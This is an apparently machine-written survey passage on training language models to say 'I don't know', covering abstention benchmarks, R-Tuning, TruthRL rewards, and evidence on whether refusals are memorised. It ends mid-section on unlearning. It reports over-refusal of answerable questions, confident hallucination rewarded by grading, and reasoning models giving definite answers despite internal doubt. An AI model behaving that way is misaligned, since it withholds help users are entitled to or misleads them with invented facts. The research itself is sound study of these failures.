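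At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. That works out to about 59% of answers correct, 5% wrong, and 37% declined or only partly answered (shares are rounded). Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong and only 10% were declined or partly answered. Fable gave more correct answers than Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, between the two.

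Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It wasn't in the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered roughly half or more of them.

Unlike EHQ-3000, this benchmark mixes questions a model can answer with questions it can't, so it provides some evidence about sensitivity. When Carbon gave a full answer, it was right about 93% of the time. If it had been declining at random, it would have known about 93% of the answers to the declined questions too, which would put its overall knowledge far above 68%, the most any model has demonstrated. Carbon must therefore mostly decline questions it would have got wrong. It might do this by recognising questions that are hard for any model, as Kadavath's models seemed to. The scores also don't show how much Carbon over-refuses.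 It may have been able to answer some of the declined questions correctly if pressed, as GPT-6 Astra did when FinCutBench removed its "I don't know" option.

The newest models don't always abstain more. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 answered 7 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the older question set. Fable 5.1 was correct on 67.2% of questions and Fable 5 on 65.4%. Their hallucination rates were 72.6% and 63.6%, which correspond to wrong answers on 23.8% and 22.0% of all questions. Correct and wrong answers therefore both rose by 1.8 points, and the net score didn't change.

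A model raises its net score on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, because an answer with probability $p$ of being right adds $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average. Someone looking up a drug dose would probably want a much higher threshold, and for that person Fable 5.1's extra answers make it slightly worse than Fable 5.

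## How models are trained to say they do not know

Unlike AA-Omniscience, most benchmarks never score a wrong guess below an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept. They also checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and may score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer with invented details.

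Developers often train a model on people's preferences between replies, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones. A plausible made-up answer can then earn a higher reward than an honest "I don't know". To train a model to say it does not know, developers have to change which responses training favors, and this requires some measure of what the model knows.

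### Labels from the model's own answers

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) measures what a model knows by asking it a set of questions with known answers, once each. Questions the model answers correctly go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set.

They then write a training text for every question, with the question, the correct answer, and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure it answered from its internal knowledge. The text ends with "I am sure" for questions in the certain set and "I am unsure" for those in the uncertain set. They fine-tune the model to predict the answer and the statement of certainty.

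Suppose a model says that the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died in Lyon. He died in Paris, so the R-Tuning training text gives Paris as the answer, followed by "I am unsure". A variant replaces the whole answer with an expression such as "I don't know". Later work often uses this variant, including *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), which chose R-Tuning because many researchers had adopted it.

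Zhang and colleagues tested the variant on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with short factual questions. The original model got 37.8% of them right. After training, it answered only 44.1% of the questions, but 86.0% of those answers were correct. The original model had got 72.2% of those same questions right, so the trained model was mostly choosing questions it could already answer. But it was apparently also declining many questions that ordinary fine-tuning would have enabled it to answer. The R-Tuned model correctly answered about 38% of all the questions, while a copy fine-tuned on the correct answers alone got 63.7% right.

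The labels describe what one model knows at one time. If a second model knows that Le Bas died in Paris and the first does not, the question belongs in the second model's certain set. Training both models to say "I don't know" would teach the second to withhold a fact it has, while training both to say "Paris" would teach the first to state a fact it lacks. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), cites several studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts made hallucination more likely. The labels can also go out of date when the model learns something new.

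A fixed list of unanswerable questions, such as the one in SelfAware, gives every model the same labels, regardless of what the model knows. R-Tuning's labels depend on the model's knowledge, so training on them could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

Another version of R-Tuning assigns the labels without checking any answers. It asks each question ten times and computes

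$$u=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $j$. The half of the questions with the highest $u$, meaning the most varied answers, go into the uncertain set. This would mislabel a model's stable mistakes, since a model that answers "Lyon" ten times out of ten has $u=0$ and learns to say that it is sure.

### Preference pairs

SFT gives the model one desired response to each question. Preference training gives it two and teaches it to favour one of them. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

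$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the better response and $y_l$ is the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability of a response under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

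Preference training can use the same knowledge labels to build its pairs. The pairs rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer when the model lacks the answer, and the correct answer above a refusal when the model has it. SFT does not include the second comparison. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* reports that a model refused fewer of the questions it could answer after preference training than after SFT.

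The choice of pairs probably matters a great deal. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) paired "I don't know" with a wrong answer on unknown questions, and a correct answer with a wrong one on known questions. DPO on these pairs barely changed how often Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly. On CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, with web pages supplied, it gave wrong answers to 43.5% of questions before training and 43.7% after. When they repeatedly built new pairs and trained again, the error rate fell to 29.5% by the third round, then rose to 33.9% in the fourth.

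### Bad labels and over-refusal

All these methods inherit errors in the labels, and some of those errors come from lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will guess right on another 15%, so 15 of every 55 questions labelled "known" are really unknown. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model got 21.2% of the questions right on a four-option knowledge test, slightly below the 25% expected from chance, so nearly all the questions labelled "known" must have been lucky guesses. After training with the "I don't know" variant, the model answered only 5.8% of the questions and got 22.0% of those right.

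Asking each question many times helps only if the rule for combining the results is neither too lenient nor too strict. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers and labeled a question unknown only if every one was wrong. Under this rule, a model that picked birthdays uniformly at random would be credited with knowing about half of them, since $1-(364/365)^{256}\approx 0.50$. A rule that requires ten correct answers out of ten would label a question unknown about 65% of the time even if the model is right 90% of the time. Stricter rules produce more "I don't know" labels, and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* found that more of these labels make a model refuse more.

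Bad labels also arise when nearly identical questions are labelled differently. A model might be asked for the birthplaces of two equally obscure footballers and happen to get one right, so one question is labelled with an answer and the other with "I don't know". Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, looked for such conflicts by comparing the model's internal representations of the questions. They matched each question labelled "I don't know" with the most similar question that had an ordinary answer, and many pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.97.

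Training a model to say "I don't know" can lead to over-refusal. Suppose the model cannot separate 100 questions into known and unknown, and 60 are labelled "I don't know" while 40 are labelled with their correct answers. The training loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of about 60% on every question. If the model then always writes its most likely reply, it declines all 100, including the 40 it got right before training. "I don't know" can be the most likely reply even with fewer than half the labels, because it is the same response every time while the correct answers all differ.

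Zhu and colleagues tried to remove the conflicts by measuring both how often a model's answers are correct and how consistent they are. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly and most consistently, and made "I don't know" the training answer for those it got wrong and answered least consistently. They dropped the rest, much as GeoDe drops questions in its gray zone. They also dropped questions that the model began to get right during a trial round of training.

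Zhu and colleagues' results make it hard to say that their method cured over-refusal. On the four-option test, Llama 3 8B trained with the usual labels got 63.9% of questions right and 21.6% wrong. With the new method, it got 53.3% right and 9.6% wrong, so its abstention rate rose from 14.5% to 37.1%. The new method did better on their own score, under which each wrong answer cancels about two correct ones for this model. That is an improvement for a user who minds errors that much, but it comes from abstaining more. The method also discards questions that a model consistently gets wrong, so training never teaches the model to decline them.

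### A reward with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning can do without fixed labels. The model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In TruthRL, a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and an abstention earns $r$, which is normally 0. As with AA-Omniscience's net score, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average. Answering therefore pays when $2p-1>r$, or

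$$p>\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

The threshold is 50% with $r=0$ and 75% with $r=0.5$. With $r=-1$, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer, so the threshold drops to zero and the incentive to guess returns.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting such a threshold into benchmark instructions. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. A correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, and "I don't know" would score 0. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3, although their paper gives it as 2. A penalty of 3 creates the same incentive as $r=0.5$, because subtracting 0.5 from each of the three rewards and doubling the result gives +1, −3 and 0. Stating the threshold in the question would allow the same model to be more cautious about a drug dose than about a pub quiz.

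The model never has to calculate $p$. TruthRL uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} .$$

Training makes responses with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose $r=0$ and a group of eight contains five correct answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions. The average reward is 0.5, so the abstentions score below average and become less likely. With one correct answer and five wrong ones instead, the average is −0.5 and the abstentions become more likely. The effect on abstentions changes direction when correct and wrong answers are equally common, which is the 50% threshold.

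The reward therefore depends on the model's own success rate in its latest responses. If training improves the model's answers to a question, the incentive to abstain disappears without anyone having to relabel the question. When Wei and colleagues added their fixed labels to the three-outcome reward, the average score across four benchmarks fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying the same while the model changed.

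They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of $r$ and tested it on CRAG, again with web pages supplied:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the answers the model gave up were therefore correct, which lies between the two thresholds, as the derivation predicts. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well, because only about 13% of the answers given up were correct. The model trained with −0.5 was therefore making guesses that earned less on average than abstaining would have, even under its own reward. These are net differences between separately trained models, so they test the derivation only roughly.

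Wei and colleagues conclude that $r=0$ works best, but they score the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same rule as the $r=0$ reward. If an abstention earned half a point, the model trained with $r=0.5$ would lead by about two points.

Without web pages, the same Llama model had to rely on its weights:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
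| None, prompt only | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

TruthRL removed more than half of the wrong answers and lost very few correct ones. R-Tuning reduced wrong answers by only 5 percentage points and correct ones by 14.3. Wei and colleagues ran R-Tuning with their lenient 256-sample labels, so it might have done better with different labels. TruthRL lost more correct answers with Qwen2.5-7B, where they fell from 30.6% to 24.9% while wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%.

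The method still needs someone to supply correct answers, and a grader that recognises them. A bad grader can cause over-refusal, just as bad labels can. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the model ended up abstaining on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rule presumably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If so, the model's apparent success rate fell below 50% on almost all questions, which made abstaining the better choice.

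### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A bare "I don't know" gives the user little to work with. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also reward a model for identifying the missing information. In one of their examples, the model is asked to find $x^2+y$, given that $x$ is positive and $\cos(\arctan x)=x$. A good reply declines to answer and points out that the question doesn't define $y$.

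The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3. They then trained it with GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.3, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. A second small model judges the explanation by comparing it with a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1. Every response can also earn a point for its format.

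On the researchers' own test, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share on which it abstained and also correctly identified the problem rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, abstained on 52.2% and also identified the problem on 46.5%. The trained model's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, while its wrongful abstention on them rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Without the training penalty for wrongful abstention, it declined 36.2% of the answerable questions.

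The model had less to learn than its low starting point suggests. With five worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model abstained on 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and explained 44.4% correctly. The reward for explanations also added less than its prominence suggests, since a model trained without it still explained 50.2% correctly. A model trained without the initial fine-tuning explained only 8.5% correctly, so the model seems to have learned to explain mainly from DeepSeek-V3's examples. Most of the test questions come from the same collection as those examples, which gives the trained model an advantage over DeepSeek-R1.

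Liang and colleagues label questions by whether they are answerable, regardless of what the model knows, so the labels give the model no reason to admit that it lacks a fact. A question about Kalai's birthday would count as answerable because Kalai has one. A model that didn't know the date would earn 0 for inventing one and −1 for saying "I don't know", so training would favour inventing a date on questions like this.

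## Does abstention training teach the boundary or memorise refusals?

R-Tuning's labels, unlike those in Abstain-R1, depend on which questions the model got right, but a model could still fit them by learning only what the refused questions have in common. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for abstention, assumes that SFT works this way. It describes such training as "memorizing specific refusal patterns rather than learning dynamic decision boundaries", and says this is why the resulting models over-refuse and do poorly in new domains.

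### The argument and its rival

The memorisation argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training examples pair questions with answers or refusals, and never include the reason for a refusal.
2. Features of the question, such as its topic, its wording or an obscure name, often predict which questions get a refusal.
3. Training settles on the easiest rule that fits the examples, and a rule based on those features is the easiest.
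4. The trained model therefore refuses certain kinds of question, without using any information about whether it has the answer.

The rival view is that pretraining already gives a model a signal that differs when it lacks knowledge, and abstention training only connects this signal to the words "I don't know". Ferrando and colleagues' experiments with Gemma suggest something like this. They found a direction for unknown names that existed before chat training and controlled refusals afterwards.

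Supervised fine-tuning examples leave out the reason for a refusal. This applies less to reinforcement learning methods like TruthRL. The reward for abstaining is fixed, but whether abstaining scores better than answering depends on how often the model's current answers are right.

The question predicts the label better in some datasets than in others. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each of their R-Tuning questions five times. On short factual questions, its answers varied more where LLaMA-7B had been wrong (an entropy of 0.69) than where LLaMA-7B had been right (0.48). LLaMA-7B's labels therefore partly reflect which questions are hard for any model. Cheang and colleagues found that a subject's monthly Wikipedia page views alone separated Llama 3 8B's correct answers from most of its errors (AUC 0.87). On Aijaz and colleagues' Wikipedia facts, popularity or question length gave an AUC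 of at most 0.60, so a rule based on popularity would have worked badly.

The premise about the easiest rule is the most doubtful. If a model already has a direction for unfamiliar names, refusing based on that direction is also a very simple rule. Experiments are needed to show which rule training finds first.

### Where the two views differ

Both views predict good results on questions that resemble the training set. They differ on these tests:

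| Test | If the model memorised kinds of question | If training connected a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a new domain | Abstention unrelated to what the model knows | Abstention mostly where the answer is missing |
| The same question in other words | Abstention changes with the wording | Abstention stays the same |
| Training on another model's labels | Learned as easily as the model's own | Harder to learn, because they conflict with the signal |
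| Questions alike in topic and wording, only some of them known | Declines all or none | Declines only those it can't answer |

There is little evidence on paraphrases or swapped labels. ParaRel, the dataset behind R-Tuning's factual questions, contains several phrasings of each fact, so a paraphrase test would have been easy, but Zhang and colleagues kept only one phrasing per fact. The nearest result on swapped labels is Wei and colleagues' finding that a model's own outdated labels made TruthRL worse. Most of the useful evidence comes from new domains and from questions that look alike.

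### New domains

Zhang and colleagues trained on 15 of ParaRel's 31 domains and held out the other 16 for testing. They concluded that abstention is a "meta-skill", a general ability that carries over to new tasks.

Their published figures make it possible to check how far abstention followed the model's knowledge. Suppose the original model gets a share $T$ of the questions right. The trained model answers a share $a$ of them, and the original model's accuracy on those is $w$. Then the trained model declines

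$$1-\frac{a\,w}{T}\ \text{ of the questions the original got right,}\qquad 1-\frac{a\,(1-w)}{1-T}\ \text{ of those it got wrong.}$$

The table applies this to the version of R-Tuning that replaces the whole answer with an expression of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues split MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, in the same way.

| Model and test | Domains | Declined, original was right | Declined, original was wrong |
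|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel | Seen in training | 16% | 80% |
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel | New | 49% | 84% |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel | Seen in training | 17% | 84% |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel | New | 40% | 86% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | Seen in training | 43% | 68% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | New | 37% | 65% |

A memorised list of topics to refuse can't explain these results. In domains LLaMA-7B had never seen in training, it was still far more likely to decline a question it would have got wrong than one it would have got right. But its sensitivity, the difference between the two columns, fell from about 65 points to 36. All of the loss came from over-refusal, because the model declined more often in these unfamiliar domains even when it had the answer. Sensitivity did not drop this way on MMLU, but it was low to begin with, partly because lucky guesses count as knowledge on a four-option test.

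ParaRel's domains are also more alike than the word "domain" suggests. They all consist of short questions about a named subject, such as where someone was born or holds citizenship. A model that had learned to decline questions about unfamiliar names would do fairly well in all of them.

The evidence Zhang and colleagues give for a general skill is weaker than this. They rely mainly on average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In the new ParaRel domains, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 13 points with LLaMA-13B but lost by 3.5 with LLaMA-7B. After training on five datasets together, it gained one to five points on an unseen sixth. Average precision also rises when a model answers more questions correctly, so these gains may not all come from recognising missing knowledge.

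Zhang and colleagues also report that R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. Models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. But this test included no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. One of the three question sets, SelfAware, does have answerable questions, but the researchers left them out.

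Sceptics cite *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that trained abstention transfers badly. The paper compares 11 existing methods of abstaining, including the usual recipe of training on "I don't know" labels. On Knowledge Crosswords, a set of hard multi-step puzzles, this recipe produced a model that abstained on every question. The training and test questions came from the same dataset, so this was not a failure to transfer. Feng and colleagues blame the large share of "I don't know" labels, which can make refusal the most likely reply to everything. They rank the recipe among the stronger existing methods overall, and say only that trained methods "might struggle" in other domains.

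### Refusing a topic the model knows

A model can learn to refuse questions on a topic whether or not it knows the answers. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) taught models to refuse questions about harmless subjects that the models knew something about. They took 394 concepts from YAGO, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. A model that learns to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

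For each concept, they fine-tuned a model on refusals to answer 40 questions, mixed with normal answers to questions from elsewhere in the tree. The table shows how often the models then refused.

| Model | The concept itself | Its sub-concepts | Its parents and siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.4% | 78.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.4% | 84.8% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 76.3% | 30.4% |
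| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 78.2% | 22.3% |

Half of the 40 training questions were about sub-concepts, so the models were partly trained to extend their refusals from rivers to the Nile. Refusals also spread substantially to oceans, which the training did not cover. The spread was even larger for combinations of concepts, such as the damage that nylon production does to rivers, where fine-tuned models refused more than half of the neighbouring questions they should have answered.

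These refusals can't reflect gaps in the model's knowledge, because the labels didn't depend on what it knew. Vasisht and colleagues therefore show that the outcome in the memorisation argument is possible, since a few dozen questions are enough to teach a model to refuse by subject, and the refusals spread to related subjects. They don't show whether the same thing happens when the labels do depend on what the model knows. If it does, a model trained to decline questions about minor footballers would probably start declining some about famous ones, which would look just like ordinary over-refusal.

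### Questions that look alike

The best test uses questions with the same wording and topic, only some of which the model can answer. Cheang and colleagues came close to this in a study of refusal training. They wrote one template for each kind of fact, so two questions of the same kind differ only in the subject's name. They trained Llama 3 8B to keep 1,000 correct answers and to refuse 1,000 questions it had got wrong. All of these wrong answers depended little on the subject's name, as when the model has barely seen the name and gives a plausible city.

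They then tested it on 200 new questions of each type. It refused 82% of the questions that had led to the same kind of error, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Because the wording was held constant, memorised phrasing can't easily explain a gap of more than 50 points. Some of the gap could come from the kind of fact being asked about, since a model gets some kinds right more often than others.

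The model did much worse on associated errors, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. It refused only 28% of these, slightly below its refusal rate for correct answers, so it hadn't learned to tell facts it knew about famous people from facts it didn't. Page views couldn't separate associated errors from correct answers either (an AUC of 0.48), because both tend to involve popular subjects. The trained refusals therefore worked only where fame was a good guide to whether the model knew the answer.

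A probe on the model's last token did slightly better on associated errors, with an AUC of 0.69, so the model had some information that the training didn't use. Training directly on these errors didn't help much. The model then refused 33% of new associated errors and only 23.5% of errors about unfamiliar subjects.

This hardly seems like memorisation in the argument's sense, because how familiar a name is depends on the model's own training data, and the model has to represent that familiarity internally. But a model can be familiar with a subject without knowing a particular fact about it, so refusals based on familiarity follow the knowledge boundary only roughly.

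### Which training examples matter

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* approaches the question from the training data. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let $f$ be the average log-probability that the model gives to abstaining on a set of 300 test questions. For an example $z$ with training loss $L(z)$, the influence is

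$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=\frac{d f}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on the example and $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive value predicts that more weight on the example would make abstention more likely.

The researchers ranked 64,000 ordinary SFT examples in this way for four small open models. In a typical example from the top of the ranking, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response is a refusal. In one from the bottom, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a confident comparison.

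They then took 1,600 examples (2.5%) from each end and retrained the models after deleting those examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. Deleting and doubling had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting worked much better. Replacing the responses with stock refusals raised the share of unanswerable questions on which OLMo2-7B abstained from 46.9% to 59.7% when the examples came from the top and to 63.3% when they came from the bottom. Rewriting 1,600 random examples raised it only to 50.2%.

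Deleting the most influential refusals did not reliably weaken abstention, as it should have if abstention consisted of individual memorised refusals. This is mild evidence against the strictest form of memorisation, though the remaining 62,400 examples could have taught the same thing. The large effect of a small rewrite fits the idea that training connects abstention to something already in the model.

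But abstention rose mainly on new questions of two types, those with no known answer and those that assumed something false, which also made up most of the 300 test questions. On questions with missing context, rewriting the influential examples often raised abstention less than rewriting random ones. If the models had learned a general rule about when they can't answer, the improvement should have extended to these questions too.

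The models also didn't get better at deciding when to abstain. OLMo2-7B made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 70.1% of questions before the rewrite, and on 70.2% and 70.0% after it. The extra correct abstentions came with about as many wrong ones. This may be because the stock refusals were the same whatever the model knew, so the rewritten data didn't reward it for distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't.

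### Training that weakens abstention

If abstention depends on a connection between an internal signal and the act of abstaining, training for something else could damage the connection while leaving the signal intact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the evidence. It combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. The questions include false premises, unknown answers, missing details and facts that have changed since the model's training. Some of the maths questions are ordinary word problems with everything before the final question deleted.

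Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before answering. In a comparison of two such models with the models they were built from, this training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science. Giving the models more room to reason made their answers more accurate but generally made abstention worse. When a question lacked necessary details, the models often made them up. In some cases, they expressed uncertainty in their working but still gave a definite final answer.

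We would expect that pattern if what a model represents internally were disconnected from what it says. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this diagnosis, finding that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem has a solution but fail to say so. The reward used in training may be the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models released after each stage of training, and found that abstention fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. That kind of training rewards a guess if it happens to be correct but never rewards abstaining.

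AbstentionBench also suggests that abstention doesn't depend on a single connection that could break. Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions whose answers are famously unknown, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect the large gap between the two question sets. However, nearly all of the benchmark's questions would be unanswerable for any model, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

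### Abstaining without abstention training

If the signal exists before abstention training, a system should be able to use it without that training. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries this by having a model answer every question and using a separate score to decide whether the user sees the answer. One such score is semantic entropy, for which the system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Changing the score's threshold makes the system answer more or less often, without retraining.

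Comparing this with a trained model is tricky, because a model that declines more will usually be right more often when it answers. The researchers therefore adjusted the threshold until both answered the same share of questions, $c$. The error rate among the answers is then

$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}} .$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

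Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects 7 of them and declines 30 questions, 24 of which it would have got wrong. That leaves 9 errors in 70 answers, or 12.9%. The formula gives the same result, with $G_{\text{ans}}=0.1$ and $G_{\text{dis}}=0.8$. The error rate alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better answers.

On three factual benchmarks, researchers compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after TruthRL training. Before TruthRL training, when semantic entropy determined which answers to withhold, 84.6% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% after training. The trained models still made fewer errors overall because they had learned to answer better.

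This led to a method called TAPS, which trains a model only to answer correctly and afterwards adds the score used to decide when to abstain. On trivia questions with Qwen2.5-7B, when each system answered 73% of them, 22.1% of the original model's answers were wrong with semantic entropy, compared with 17.7% for TAPS and 16.2% for TruthRL. With a probe as the score, TAPS had an average error rate across all the tests that was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's.

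These results favour the signal view, at least on where the ability to tell the cases apart comes from. Semantic entropy needs no refusals, labels or changes to the model, yet it identifies wrong answers as well as a model trained to abstain. Abstention training therefore seems to add little to the information already available. It is less clear that TruthRL uses the same information, because a model that had learned which kinds of question are hard might also reach 84%.

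The signal may also shift during training. In Llama 3.1 8B, training for accuracy often made semantic entropy a worse guide to errors, while a probe refitted afterwards held up better. The information was still in the model, but a connection to it learned before this training might no longer have worked properly.

### A partial connection

A mixed account fits the evidence better than either the memorisation argument or the simple signal view. Training connects a real signal, mostly familiarity with the subject, to refusal for questions that resemble the training set. On other questions, the model falls back on a general tendency to decline or to answer. Memorisation alone doesn't explain why trained models decline selectively in domains they never practised on, or why their refusals depend on more than wording. The simple signal view fails because a general connection between the signal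 and refusal would have caught associated errors and extended beyond the two types of question in the influence experiment.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) illustrates a possible downside of that tendency. It tested versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned to abstain, using questions that came with retrieved documents. In the 7-billion-parameter version, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 57.0% to 89.7%. But the fine-tuned model attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions, while models without such training attempted at least 78.7%. The gap between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions was about 32 points, down from at least 35 before fine-tuning.

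The fine-tuned model was poor at choosing which questions to decline. The original model got 57.9% of all the answerable questions right, and 52.4% of those that the fine-tuned model declined. By the same arithmetic as for R-Tuning, the fine-tuned model declined 52% of the answerable questions that the original had got right and 65% of the rest. The difference, a sensitivity of 13 points, is far below what R-Tuning achieved on ParaRel. The comparison is imperfect because a model that uses retrieved documents can decline after reading a poor one even if it knows the answer.

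All of these tests compare different questions, so another feature, such as how famous the subject is or how hard the question is, could always explain a refusal. An experiment can avoid this by keeping the question fixed and changing what the model knows, either by removing a fact or by teaching a new one. A model that had memorised a refusal would keep giving it after learning the answer.

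## Whether a model can tell that knowledge has been removed

Unlearning makes such an experiment possible. A researcher can ask a model where the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born, train it further until it has lost the answer, and ask again. The researcher chose which facts to remove, so they don't have to infer the gaps from wrong answers. The forget set is the facts researchers want to remove, and the retain set is everything the model should keep. After unlearning, a model that could tell the two apart would abstain much more often than before on the forget set, but no more often on the retain set.

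The test depends on how completely the knowledge was removed, and knowledge that seems to be gone often remains in the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe a capability as extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. A reply of "I don't know" also doesn't show why the knowledge is missing. Unlearning doesn't normally teach a model that something was deleted, so we can at most expect it to treat a removed fact like any other fact it doesn't know.

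### Three ways to make a model forget

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested nine unlearning methods. Most such methods minimise a sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where the second term penalises damage to the retain set and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The methods fall into three families according to how they make the model forget.

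Refusal training is ordinary SFT with a refusal as the target response to every question in the forget set. The loss trains the model to refuse but doesn't require the knowledge to be removed.

Other methods scramble the model's internal features. The best known, RMU, runs the model on texts about the unwanted topic and trains it until the activations at a chosen layer resemble a fixed random vector $u$:

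$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert h_t(x)-c\,u\rVert^2\right].$$

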